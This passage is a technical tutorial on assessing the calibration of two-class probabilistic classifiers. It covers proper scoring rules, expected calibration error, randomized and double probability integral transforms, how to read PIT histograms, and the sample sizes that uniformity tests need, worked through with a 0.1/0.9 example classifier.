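# Checking classifier calibration with probability integral transforms and monotone regression

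## Calibration and the probability integral transform

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the frequencies with which the predicted events occur. Suppose a spam filter gives each of 1,000 messages a 70% chance of being spam. If about 700 of them are spam, the filter is calibrated at that value. If only 500 are, anyone who acts on the 70% will throw away too much legitimate mail. One way to check calibration is to compute the probability integral transform (PIT) for each case and see whether the resulting numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Another is to estimate the observed frequency at each predicted probability with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve to the outcomes.

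### Predicted probabilities and observed frequencies

A probabilistic classifier takes the features X of a case, such as the words in an email, and outputs a probability for each class. With two classes, labelled Y = 0 and Y = 1, it needs to output only p, its estimate of the posterior probability P(Y = 1 | X), which is the probability of class 1 given the features. We observe only the labels, not the posterior probability, and a single label cannot show whether a prediction of 0.7 was right.

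Calibration is a weaker requirement, and data can test it. Write q(p) for the true frequency of Y = 1 among all cases with prediction p. The classifier is calibrated when

q(p) = P(Y = 1 | prediction p) = p

for every p that occurs. The function q is the calibration curve, and its plot against p is a reliability diagram, on which a calibrated classifier lies along the diagonal. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, reproduce an early table of this kind, published by Hallenbeck in 1920, which sorts 123 rain forecasts into bands. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, or 23% of them, which is about right. It followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%. That looks too high, but with 15 forecasts a gap of one or two rainy days is well within chance.

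A calibrated prediction need not equal the posterior probability. In a ten-case example from the same survey, six cases have a predicted probability of 0.6 for class 1. The true posterior probability is 0.5 for two of them and 0 for the other four, so one case in six belongs to class 1 and q(0.6) = 1/6. Replacing 0.6 with 1/6 would make the prediction calibrated, but it would still differ from the true posterior probability in all six cases.

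Suppose a classifier predicts 0.1 for half of the cases and 0.9 for the other half. Class 1 occurs in 20% of the cases with prediction 0.1 and in 80% of those with prediction 0.9, so q(0.1) = 0.2 and q(0.9) = 0.8. Both predictions are too extreme, which is called overconfidence. The average prediction and the overall frequency of class 1 are both 0.5, so comparing averages would not reveal the error.

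Discrimination, unlike calibration, measures how well the predictions separate cases with different outcomes. The 0.1/0.9 classifier discriminates fairly well, since class 1 is four times as common in one of its groups as in the other. Changing its outputs to 0.2 and 0.8 would make it perfectly calibrated without changing how it sorts the cases. A classifier that predicts 0.5 for every case is also perfectly calibrated in this example, but it has no discrimination.

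### Proper scoring rules and calibration error

A scoring rule S(p, y) is a loss for predicting p when the label turns out to be y. It is proper if, whatever the true probability q, predicting q itself gives the lowest expected loss:

q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0) ≥ q S(q, 1) + (1 − q) S(q, 0) for every p.

It is strictly proper if equality holds only at p = q. Two strictly proper rules are in common use:

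Brier score: S(p, y) = (p − y)²

Log loss: S(p, y) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the predicted probability and q is the true one. Only the first term depends on the prediction, so the expected score is lowest when p = q. (Brier's original definition adds the squared errors for both classes, which doubles the score.)

Replacing q with q(p) and averaging the same identity over cases splits the Brier score into a calibration part and a remainder. For the 0.1/0.9 classifier, this gives 0.17 = 0.01 + 0.16. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, split the remainder further and write the mean score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the score of a constant prediction at the overall frequency. The classifier's score is then 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25, so its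 overconfidence raises the score much less than its discrimination lowers it.

The expected calibration error (ECE) leaves discrimination out. It is the average distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal:

ECE = E |q(p) − p|.

| Predictions | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.545 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5 for every case | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0 |

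An ECE of 0 therefore does not mean that a classifier is useful, and Silva Filho and colleagues advise reporting calibration errors together with proper scoring rules.

In practice q is unknown, and the ECE needs an estimate. The common one sorts N cases into bins by predicted probability and computes

Σ (n_m / N) |ȳ_m − p̄_m|,

where bin m holds n_m cases with mean prediction p̄_m and a fraction ȳ_m of labels equal to 1. The answer depends on the bins. For a toy set of 30 cases, Silva Filho and colleagues obtain 0.187 with five bins of equal width; a single bin for the same cases gives 0.086. With the 0.1/0.9 classifier a single bin does worse still. The two errors cancel and the estimate tends to 0, although the true value is 0.1.

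### The transform for a continuous outcome

The transform is easiest to understand for a continuous quantity. A probabilistic forecast of tomorrow's temperature can take the form of a predictive distribution function F, where F(y) is the predicted probability that the temperature Y will be at most y. The PIT is the predictive distribution function evaluated at the outcome that occurred:

Z = F(Y).

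An outcome at the median of the forecast gives Z = 0.5. A value of 0.98 means the forecast put 2% of its probability on anything warmer.

If F is continuous and Y really has distribution F, then Z is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. To prove it, take any z between 0 and 1. Since F is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, it reaches the value z somewhere; let y be the largest point at which F(y) = z. Because F never decreases, F(Y) ≤ z happens exactly when Y ≤ y. Therefore

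P(Z ≤ z) = P(Y ≤ y) = F(y) = z,

and that is the distribution function of a uniform variable.

For a single, fixed F the converse also holds. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, give a short proof that if Y is continuous and F(Y) is uniform, then Y has distribution F. So, whatever F is, we can check whether data came from F by checking whether their transformed values are uniform.

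Statisticians first used the transform for significance tests. Ronald Fisher used it in the 1932 edition of his *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* to combine several independent tests into one. As Brainder's *The logic of the Fisher method to combine P-values* (2012) explains, this works because the p-value of a test with a continuous statistic is itself a probability integral transform, so it is uniform when the null hypothesis is true. Karl Pearson and Jerzy Neyman also proposed tests based on the transform, and Egon Pearson's *The probability integral transformation for testing goodness of fit* (1938) compared their proposals with Fisher's. Rosenblatt's *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* (1952) extended the idea to several variables. His method transforms the first variable by its own distribution function and each later one by its conditional distribution function given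 those before it, which produces independent uniform variables.

*Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984) extended the transform from testing a distribution to judging a forecaster. Forecasts differ from day to day, so there is no single F to test, but each day still yields one value of Z, and these values should be uniform if the forecasts are right. *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1998) popularized the method in economics. It showed that correct one-step-ahead forecasts give values that are independent as well as uniform. It also recommended plotting a histogram, because the shape suggests why the values are not uniform, while a formal test that rejects uniformity gives little hint of the reason. A U shape usually means that the predictive distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle that they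 are too wide, and a slope that they are biased.

Diebold and colleagues also found a limit of the method. They simulated 8,000 returns with volatility that changed over time, and used the second half to evaluate forecasts. One forecast was the long-run distribution of returns, estimated from the first half and used unchanged every day. The histogram of its transform values was almost perfectly flat, even though the forecast ignored every change in volatility. The fault appeared only in the squared deviations of the transform from its mean, which were correlated from one day to the next because values near 0 or 1 clustered in volatile periods.

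### Wrong forecasts with a uniform transform

The long-run forecast is the correct distribution for someone who knows nothing about the current day. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, constructed a worse case, the "unfocused forecaster", whose transform is exactly uniform even though its distributions are wrong.

On each occasion, μ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome Y is then drawn from N(μ, 1). The ideal forecast is N(μ, 1). The unfocused forecaster knows μ but issues an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1), where τ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Half of the forecasts are therefore centered too high and half too low.

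To see that Z is uniform, measure everything from μ and write Φ for the standard normal distribution function. The forecast is then A(x) = ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)] when τ = +1, and B(x) = ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x + 1)] when τ = −1. Pick any z between 0 and 1 and let x be the point where A(x) = z. Substituting x − 1 into B gives

B(x − 1) = ½[Φ(x − 1) + Φ(x)] = A(x) = z,

so B reaches the value z at x − 1. The outcome, measured from μ, has distribution Φ. Hence Z ≤ z has probability Φ(x) when τ = +1 and Φ(x − 1) when τ = −1. The average of the two is ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)], which is z again.

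At z = ½, for instance, 69% of outcomes fall below the median of a forecast that is too high, and 31% fall below the median of one that is too low. Pooling the two gives 50%. In a simulation with 10,000 outcomes, Gneiting and colleagues found that the forecaster's 50% and 90% prediction intervals contained the outcome 50.1% and 90.1% of the time, which is as good as the ideal forecaster's coverage.

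Still, the outcomes that follow a given forecast need not have the distribution it specifies. When the mixture is centred at 1, its components are centred at 0.5 and 1.5. One of these two numbers is μ, and since μ clusters around 0, it is 0.5 about 73% of the time. The outcomes that follow such forecasts therefore average about 0.77, not 1. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, state more generally that no body of information, however small, makes the unfocused forecast the correct conditional distribution.

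Other checks do catch it. The average of all its predictive distributions is more spread out than the outcomes, and its 90% intervals have a mean width of 3.68, against 3.29 for the ideal forecaster. Its mean logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule equal to the log loss computed from a predictive density, is also worse, at 1.53 against 1.41. The proof that a uniform F(Y) implies the right distribution does not apply here because it assumes one fixed F. When F changes from case to case, errors in opposite directions can cancel in the pooled values of Z.

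### The plain transform and a two-class label

A classifier's outcome is a label, so its predictive distribution function is not continuous, and the uniformity proof fails at its first step. The function is 0 below y = 0, jumps to 1 − p at y = 0, and jumps to 1 at y = 1. For a given prediction, the plain transform F(Y) therefore equals 1 − p if Y = 0 and 1 if Y = 1.

F(Y) is not uniform even when the prediction is correct. If p = 0.8 and class 1 occurs 80% of the time, F(Y) is 0.2 in 20% of cases and 1 in the rest. For the 0.1/0.9 classifier, F(Y) is 0.1 in 10% of all cases, 0.9 in 40% and 1 in 50%. If the classifier were calibrated, with true frequencies of 0.1 and 0.9, the shares would be 5%, 45% and 50%. Neither distribution is close to uniform, so a test of uniformity would reject both the calibrated classifier and the overconfident one. The usual fix is the randomized PIT, which draws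 a point uniformly at random from within the jump of F at the observed label.

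## The transform for a two-class label, and why uniformity means calibration

### Drawing a point inside the jump

For a prediction p, the jump of the predictive distribution function F runs from 0 to 1 − p at label 0 and from 1 − p to 1 at label 1. Let V be uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of both the prediction and the label. The randomized PIT is then

Z = V(1 − p) if Y = 0,

Z = (1 − p) + Vp if Y = 1.

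The point 1 − p divides the unit interval into two pieces. The left piece belongs to class 0 and has length 1 − p, the predicted probability of class 0. The right piece belongs to class 1 and has length p. If a spam filter gives a message a 0.8 probability of being spam and the message is spam, Z falls between 0.2 and 1. If the message is legitimate, Z falls between 0 and 0.2.

Suppose 80% of the messages with this prediction are spam. Then Z lands in the right piece with probability 0.8, which is the length of that piece, and it is equally likely to land anywhere within it. The same goes for the left piece, so Z is uniform. This holds for every prediction with q(p) = p, and a mixture of uniform variables is uniform, so a calibrated classifier has a uniform Z.

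The same construction works for any outcome if Z = F(Y−) + V[F(Y) − F(Y−)], where F(Y−) is the height of F just before its jump at Y. For a continuous outcome, the jump has height zero, so V drops out and Z is the ordinary transform. Gneiting and Ranjan use this general form and credit Rüschendorf (1981) with proving that Z is uniform for any fixed, correct F.

Predictions of exactly 0 or 1 need separate treatment. If p = 1, the left piece has length zero, so Z equals V and can be anywhere when class 1 occurs, but is exactly 0 when class 0 occurs. Likewise, a prediction of p = 0 followed by class 1 gives Z = 1 exactly. Such mistakes create atoms, which are single points that carry positive probability. If a share h of all predictions equals 1, the atom at 0 has probability h(1 − q(1)). A uniform variable has no atoms, so even one Z of exactly 0 or 1 in the data means that a label occurred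 to which the classifier had assigned zero probability. Rounding can cause this, as when software stores 0.99997 as 1.

### From a uniform transform back to calibration

With a two-class label, a uniform Z implies calibration. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that Z is uniform if and only if q(p) = p for almost every prediction. In that case, F is also the correct distribution of the label for someone who knows only the prediction. Uniformity does not guarantee correct distributions in general, since the unfocused forecaster has a uniform transform although its distributions are wrong.

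To see why, take a prediction p strictly between 0 and 1 and write q for q(p). With probability 1 − q the label is 0, and Z is then spread evenly over a piece of length 1 − p. With probability q the label is 1, and Z is spread evenly over a piece of length p. Given this prediction, the density of Z is therefore

(1 − q)/(1 − p) for z below 1 − p,

q/p for z above 1 − p.

Both values are 1 if q = p. If class 1 occurs more often than predicted, the density steps up at 1 − p, and if it occurs less often, the density steps down. The size of the step is

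q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p)/(p(1 − p)).

Now average over all predictions. Let g be the density of the predictions and f the density of Z over all cases. At a given z, cases with a prediction t below 1 − z contribute their left-hand value and cases with t above 1 − z contribute their right-hand value:

f(z) = ∫₀^(1−z) [(1 − q(t))/(1 − t)] g(t) dt + ∫_(1−z)^1 [q(t)/t] g(t) dt.

Increasing z slightly moves the boundary between the two integrals, so only the predictions at the boundary affect the derivative:

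f′(z) = g(1 − z) [q(1 − z)/(1 − z) − (1 − q(1 − z))/z].

Setting t = 1 − z and rearranging gives

q(t) − t = t(1 − t) f′(1 − t)/g(t).

If Z is uniform, f′ is zero everywhere. The right-hand side is then zero, so q(t) = t at every t where predictions occur.

Many classifiers give only a limited number of distinct predictions, which have no density g. In that case f is a step function. A prediction t that occurs in a share h of the cases produces a step of

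h(q(t) − t)/(t(1 − t))

at z = 1 − t, and f is flat only if every step is zero. The proof by Gneiting and Ranjan covers both situations, and any mixture of them, with one argument. If f is constant, then the errors q(p) − p, each divided by p(1 − p), must average zero over the predictions in every interval between 0 and 1. A function that averages zero over every interval is itself zero, apart from a set of predictions with no probability. Predictions of exactly 0 and 1 must be correct too, because errors there would create atoms.

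Errors at different predictions cannot cancel, because each produces a single step in the density of the transform, at a point no other prediction shares. An error at the prediction 0.3, for example, produces a step at z = 0.7. The unfocused forecaster's errors do cancel because the outcome is continuous, so forecasts that are too high and too low distort the density over the whole interval in opposite ways. With three or more classes, a prediction can have two or more steps, different predictions can have steps at the same point, and uniformity and calibration are no longer equivalent.

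Neither calibration nor the uniformity of Z measures discrimination, which is how well the classifier separates the two classes. The theorem concerns the true distribution of Z, so deciding whether a finite sample is close enough to uniform requires a statistical test.

### The density for the 0.1/0.9 classifier

For the 0.1/0.9 classifier, whose true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8, the density of Z has three levels. After a prediction of 0.1, the cut is at 0.9. The density is 0.8/0.9 = 0.889 to the left of it and 0.2/0.1 = 2 to the right. After a prediction of 0.9, the cut is at 0.1, with a density of 2 to the left and 0.889 to the right. Each prediction makes up half of the cases, so the density over all cases is

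1.444 for z between 0 and 0.1,

0.889 for z between 0.1 and 0.9,

1.444 for z between 0.9 and 1.

With 1,000 cases and ten bars of equal width, we would expect about 144 values in each of the two end bars and 89 in each of the other eight. A calibrated classifier would put about 100 in every bar.

We can recover the true frequencies from the steps in the density. At z = 0.9 the density rises by 0.556. This step corresponds to the prediction 0.1, which occurs in half of the cases. The prediction's error is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.556/0.5 = 0.1, so q(0.1) = 0.2. At z = 0.1 the density falls by the same amount, which gives q(0.9) = 0.8. The two errors cancel in a single-bin estimate of the ECE, but here they appear as separate steps near opposite ends of the interval.

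### Reading the shape of a histogram

A histogram of Z estimates f. Since f′(1 − t) has the same sign as q(t) − t, the histogram rises where predictions are too low and falls where they are too high. The horizontal axis is reversed, so low predicted probabilities affect the right-hand side of the histogram and high ones affect the left.

An overconfident classifier's low predictions are too low and its high predictions are too high. Its histogram falls on the left and rises on the right, forming a U. Underconfidence reverses both errors and produces a hump. If the classifier gives class 1 too much probability throughout, the histogram slopes down from left to right, and if it gives class 1 too little, the histogram slopes up. The same shapes occur with continuous outcomes, but with two classes they follow from an exact formula and can be read more directly. Podsztavek, Jordan and colleagues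 (2024) describe PIT histograms in regression as often difficult to interpret, and they trained a model on synthetic data to interpret them.

The table keeps the same two equally large groups of cases, with true frequencies of 0.2 and 0.8, and changes only the predictions.

| Predictions | Type of error | Density of Z, from left to right | Mean of Z | Variance of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | none | 1 throughout | 0.50 | 0.0833 |
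| 0.1 and 0.9 | overconfident | 1.44 up to 0.1, 0.89 up to 0.9, then 1.44 | 0.50 | 0.0967 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | underconfident | 0.90 up to 0.3, 1.14 up to 0.7, then 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.0767 |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | class 1 too probable | 1.57 up to 0.1, 1.02 up to 0.7, then 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.0842 |

Changes in the density's height matter, not the height itself. In the row for 0.1 and 0.9, the density is 0.89 across the whole middle of the interval because the two ends are high and the total area must be 1. There are no predictions near 0.5, so the low density there does not mean that such predictions are wrong.

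The number of bars also affects the histogram's shape. Ten bars suit the 0.1/0.9 classifier because the steps in its density fall exactly on bar edges. With five bars, each end bar averages a high stretch and a low one and reaches only 1.17, so the U looks much shallower.

The height of the step is the error divided by t(1 − t), so small errors near 0 and 1 produce large steps. If a prediction of 0.01 should have been 0.02, the step is about as high as if a prediction of 0.5 should have been 0.75, provided the two predictions are equally common. But the step for 0.01 is at z = 0.99, so the raised part is only 0.01 wide. If every case had that prediction, the last of ten bars would rise to just 1.09, although the event is twice as frequent as predicted. For rare events, it helps to draw much narrower bars at the ends.

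It doesn't matter which class is labelled 1. Swapping the labels replaces p with 1 − p and reflects the histogram left to right, so a U shape remains a U shape and a downward slope becomes an upward one. Resin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of classes, reversing their order does not affect whether Z is uniform.

### The mean and the variance

Two numbers summarize part of the histogram. Given p, the average of Z is (1 − p)/2 when the label is 0 and 1 − p/2 when it is 1. Weighting these by 1 − q and q gives ½ + (q − p)/2, and averaging over cases gives

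E[Z] = ½ + ½(P(Y = 1) − E[p]).

The mean of Z therefore compares only the average prediction with the overall frequency of class 1. In the table, it detects the error in the last row but misses the overconfidence and underconfidence.

The variance of a uniform variable is 1/12, or about 0.0833. A similar calculation for Z² gives

E[Z²] = ⅓ + ⅓ E[(q(p) − p)(2 − p)].

When the average prediction equals the overall frequency, E[q(p) − p] is zero and the variance simplifies to

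Var(Z) = 1/12 − ⅓ E[p(q(p) − p)].

The last expectation is the covariance between the prediction and its error q(p) − p. Overconfidence makes this covariance negative, because the highest predictions are too high, so the variance exceeds 1/12. For the 0.1/0.9 classifier, the covariance is −0.04 and the variance is 0.0833 + 0.0133 = 0.0967. Underconfidence makes the covariance positive and the variance less than 1/12.

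Gneiting and Ranjan call a forecast underdispersed if Var(Z) is above 1/12 and overdispersed if it is below. The terms describe the predictive distributions, not the histogram, so an overconfident classifier is underdispersed. The variance is at most ¼. A classifier reaches that limit if it always predicts 0 or 1, is always wrong, and the two classes are equally common, because Z is then 0 half the time and 1 the other half.

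A classifier can be miscalibrated even when Z has mean ½ and variance 1/12. Suppose it predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally often, and the true frequencies are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The errors are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1. They average zero and are uncorrelated with the predictions, so the mean of Z is exactly ½ and its variance is exactly 1/12. But Z is still not uniform, since its density is 0.925 up to 0.2, 1.133 from 0.2 to 0.5, 0.867 from 0.5 to 0.8 and 1.075 above 0.8.

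### Averaging over the random draw

Because V is drawn at random, two people who apply the transform to the same predictions and labels will get different values of Z and slightly different histograms. Fixing V at ½ would remove this variation, but Z would then take only the values (1 − p)/2 and 1 − p/2 for a given prediction p, and it would not be uniform for a calibrated classifier.

Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive model assessment for count data*, proposed a better solution, which is to average over V exactly. Instead of one random point, each case contributes the whole distribution of points that V could have produced. For case i, with prediction p_i, the distribution function is

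F_i(u) = u/(1 − p_i) up to u = 1 − p_i, and 1 after that, if the label is 0;

F_i(u) = 0 up to u = 1 − p_i, and (u − 1 + p_i)/p_i after that, if the label is 1.

Averaging these functions over the n cases gives F̄(u), and the share of the histogram between two edges a and b is F̄(b) − F̄(a). With ten bars, a case with prediction 0.8 and label 1 adds 1/8 to the count in each of the eight bars between 0.2 and 1. A case with the same prediction and label 0 adds 1/2 to the count in each of the first two bars.

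The expected value of F̄(u) is G(u) = P(Z ≤ u), the distribution function of the randomized PIT. The equivalence theorem and the rules for reading shapes therefore still apply, and the bars are more stable. With 1,000 cases from the 0.1/0.9 classifier, the first of ten bars has an expected height of 1.44, with a standard error of 0.11 under randomization and 0.09 under averaging. For a middle bar, averaging reduces the standard error from 0.09 to 0.014, because most cases that can contribute to the bar add the same small fraction to it.

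Paul and Meyer implemented the averaged histogram in the R package *surveillance*, and *pit_histogram_sample*, an R function for forecasts of counts, offers it alongside the randomized version. But averaging leaves no single number for each case, so the usual tests of uniformity, which require a sample of independent values, do not apply directly. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) instead bases a formal test for models of ordered choices on a nonrandomized transform that assigns each observation a function of u. The paper presents the lack of added noise as an advantage for the test's power to detect a wrong model.

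### The double transform

Yang (2024), in *Double Probability Integral Transform Residuals for Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes*, removes the randomness in another way and still keeps one number per case. Yang calculates H, the distribution function that the plain transform F(Y) should have if the predictions are right, and applies it to F(Y) as a second probability integral transform. If F(Y) varies continuously, the ordinary proof applies and H(F(Y)) is uniform under a correct model. This requires predictions that vary continuously from case to case, so Yang assumes that at least one feature is continuous.

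With two classes and any s below 1, F(Y) is at most s exactly when the label is 0 and 1 − p is at most s, which means that p is at least 1 − s. If the predictions are right, the probability of this is

H(s) = E[(1 − p) · 1(p ≥ 1 − s)],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. To estimate H for case i, Yang averages over the other n − 1 cases, because including the case itself would introduce a bias. Suppose case i has prediction 0.6 and label 0, and four other cases have predictions 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Only the last two are at least 0.6, so the double PIT of case i is (0.3 + 0.1)/4 = 0.1.

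The original transform doesn't work for label 1, because F(Y) is then 1 whatever the prediction was, and every such case has a double PIT of 1. The cases with label 0 cover only the range from 0 to the average predicted probability of class 0. Yang therefore uses an altered version for the top class, which starts from F(Y − 1), the height just before the jump, and transforms it by its own expected distribution. In the small example, if case i had label 1, its altered value would be (0.8 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.825. Each other case contributes 1 if its prediction is at least 0.6, and its predicted probability of class 0 otherwise. Together, the original values for label 0 and the altered values for label 1 cover the whole interval, and they are uniform if the model is correct.

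The double PIT gives everyone the same numbers for the same data, but its distribution depends on the features even when the model is right. It is then uniform only over all cases together, while the randomized Z is uniform for cases with any given features. Yang finds that plots of the residuals against a feature are therefore not informative, and adds a separate curve that compares running totals of the outcomes and of the fitted means.

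Resin and colleagues turned the idea into a definition of calibration. Let K be the actual distribution function of F(Y). A forecast has double PIT calibration if H(s) = K(s) for every s between 0 and 1. For discrete outcomes in general, a forecast can have this property without the randomized Z being uniform, and vice versa. For a two-class label, Resin and colleagues prove that double PIT calibration is equivalent to ordinary calibration.

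The proof is shorter than the one for the randomized transform. The actual probability that F(Y) ≤ s has the same form as H(s), with the true frequency of class 0 in place of the predicted one:

K(s) = E[(1 − q(p)) · 1(p ≥ 1 − s)].

Subtracting gives

H(s) − K(s) = E[(q(p) − p) · 1(p ≥ 1 − s)].

If this is zero for every s, then subtracting its values at two choices of s shows that the errors average zero over the predictions in any interval, so q(p) = p, as before. The errors here are not multiplied by 1/(p(1 − p)), so errors at predictions near 0 and 1 get no extra weight.

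The argument does not cover predictions of exactly p = 0. F(Y) then equals 1 whichever label occurs, so an error leaves H and K unchanged. A classifier that always predicts 0 would have double PIT calibration even if half of the cases belonged to class 1. The randomized transform detects this mistake because it creates an atom at 1.

For the 0.1/0.9 classifier, K(0.1) = 0.10 and H(0.1) = 0.05, so we can detect the overconfidence from the plain transform if we compare it with H instead of a uniform distribution. Because this classifier gives only two predictions, H(F(Y)) would not be uniform even if the classifier were calibrated, and we have to compare H and K directly.

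The original double PIT works without alteration on cases with label 0, but checking only those cases can miss miscalibration. *Hierarchies of Calibration* gives an example. In the notation used here, predictions are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the true frequency of class 1 is q(p) = 2p − 1, so class 0 always has twice its predicted probability. A prediction of 0.9 should have been 0.8, and one of 0.7 should have been 0.4.

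For s up to ½, H(s) = s² and K(s) = 2s², so the two functions differ only by a factor of 2. That factor disappears among cases with label 0, because conditioning on the label divides by the total frequency of class 0. The double PIT values for these cases are exactly uniform between 0 and ¼, just as they would be if the classifier were calibrated. Resin and colleagues therefore require a second comparison, between the observed share of class 0 (½ in the example) and its average predicted probability (¼). No second comparison is needed with the randomized transform, because its density falls from 2 at z = 0 to 0.61 at z = ½ and stays there, a downward pattern that shows the classifier gives class 1 too much probability.

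## Testing uniformity, and why it needs more data than a direct check

A histogram of PIT values from a finite sample is almost never perfectly flat, even if the classifier is calibrated. With 1,000 values and ten bars, each bar's count typically differs from the expected 100 by about 10 through chance alone. A test of uniformity sets a limit on how much unevenness we can attribute to chance.

### The standard tests

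We compute one randomized value Z for each of n labelled cases. The empirical distribution function Ĝ(u) is the share of these values that are at most u, and it estimates G(u). If the classifier is calibrated, G(u) = u, so the plot of Ĝ should stay close to the diagonal.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest vertical distance from the diagonal:

D = max |Ĝ(u) − u|.

If the values are independent and uniform, the standard deviation of Ĝ(u) at any one u is √(u(1 − u)/n). To judge the largest distance D over all u, we need the joint behaviour of the whole curve. *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* (Lis, 2026) explains that Donsker's theorem provides this. As n grows, √n(Ĝ(u) − u) behaves like a Brownian bridge, a random path that starts and ends at 0. Only 5% of such paths move more than 1.36 from 0, so the test rejects uniformity at the 5% level when D exceeds 1.36/√n. For 1,000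 cases, this threshold is 0.043.

The Cramér-von Mises test adds up squared distances along the whole curve. If Z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value, the statistic is

W² = 1/(12n) + Σ (Z₍ᵢ₎ − (2i − 1)/(2n))²,

and its 5% critical value is about 0.46. A chi-square test works on the histogram instead. With K equal bars and O_k values in bar k, it computes

Σ (O_k − n/K)²/(n/K),

and the critical value depends on K. It is 16.9 for ten bars.

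### Simultaneous bands for the distribution plot

A single test statistic doesn't show where the values depart from uniformity. In *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021) draw limits around the diagonal that contain the whole curve for a uniform sample 95% of the time. Their simulation method has five steps.

1. Choose points u₁, …, u_K between 0 and 1 at which to evaluate Ĝ.
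2. At each point, use the fact that nĜ(u_i) has a binomial distribution with n trials and probability u_i. With n = 100 and u_i = 0.1, for example, the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 5 to 16 values, so the limits for Ĝ(0.1) are 0.05 and 0.16.
3. Widen these limits, because a curve that has a 5% chance of leaving them at each point has a much larger chance of leaving them somewhere. To find out by how much, simulate many uniform samples of size n. For each sample, calculate the binomial tail probability of its count at every point, and record twice the smallest one.
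4. Let γ be the 5% quantile of the recorded numbers.
5. Draw the limits at each point so that they cut off a probability of γ/2 in each tail.

Säilynoja and colleagues also give a faster method, which directly calculates the probability of staying inside the limits. If r values lie below u_i, the other n − r are uniformly distributed above it, so the number of those that fall below the next point is again binomial. Working from left to right gives the probability for any γ, and a numerical search finds the γ that makes it 95%. For 250 values, this cut the computing time from 10 seconds to 0.6 seconds.

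Säilynoja and colleagues recommend plotting Ĝ(u) − u, because the band around the diagonal becomes very thin in large samples. A U-shaped histogram then appears as a curve that rises at both ends and falls in the middle. The plot also doesn't require choosing the number of bars. In one of their examples, a sample of 250 values stays within the limits for each bar of a 20-bar histogram but goes outside them in a 50-bar one, while its distribution curve stays inside the band.

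The binomial limits are closest together near 0 and 1, where Ĝ varies least, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov limit is the same everywhere, so the bands are more sensitive than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to errors in the tails. In simulations with 100 values, the bands detected most departures about as often as tests designed for each kind, but did somewhat worse when the values clustered around ½, the pattern that underconfidence produces. Guchenko (2026), in *Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics*, builds simulated limits for combinations of the sorted values and reports more power than these bands and the classical tests.

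### The sample size for the 0.1/0.9 classifier

Every prediction of the 0.1/0.9 classifier is off by 0.10. The density of Z is 1.444 up to 0.1, so G(0.1) = 0.144. The curve is therefore 0.044 above the diagonal at 0.1 and, by symmetry, 0.044 below it at 0.9. These are the largest gaps between the curve and the diagonal. Setting 0.044 equal to 1.36/√n gives n ≈ 940.

We can also test the predictions directly, without the transform. For each group g of cases with the same prediction p_g, compare the observed frequency ȳ_g with p_g:

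Σ n_g (ȳ_g − p_g)²/(p_g(1 − p_g)).

For a calibrated classifier with two predictions, this statistic has approximately a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of 5.99. Here each group has n/2 cases and an error of 0.10, which adds (n/2) × 0.01/0.09 = n/18 to the statistic's expected value. The two groups together add n/9, called the noncentrality, which reaches 5.99 at n ≈ 54.

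The same calculation for other tests gives the following sample sizes.

| Test | 5% critical value | Labels at which the classifier's error reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on Z | 1.36/√n | 940 |
| Cramér-von Mises on Z | 0.46 | 700 |
| Chi-square on Z, 5 equal bars | 9.49 | 510 |
| Chi-square on Z, 10 equal bars | 16.92 | 340 |
| Chi-square on Z, 3 bars cut at 0.1 and 0.9 | 5.99 | 120 |
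| Chi-square on the two prediction groups | 5.99 | 54 |

These thresholds make the gap between the first and last rows look larger than it is, because chance variation also helps push a statistic over the limit. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects the error about 90% of the time with 940 labels, while the direct test detects it about 60% of the time with 54. For an 80% chance of detection, large-sample approximations give roughly 750 labels for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and 95 for the direct test, so the transform still needs about eight times as much data.

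### Why the transform loses power

Much of the loss comes from mixing cases with different predictions. Among cases with prediction 0.9, Z is at most 0.1 exactly when the label is 0. This happens 20% of the time instead of the 10% that calibration would give, so the whole error of 0.10 is visible. Among cases with prediction 0.1, Z is at most 0.1 in 8.9% of cases instead of 10%. Averaging the two departures, +0.100 and −0.011, gives the pooled departure of 0.044.

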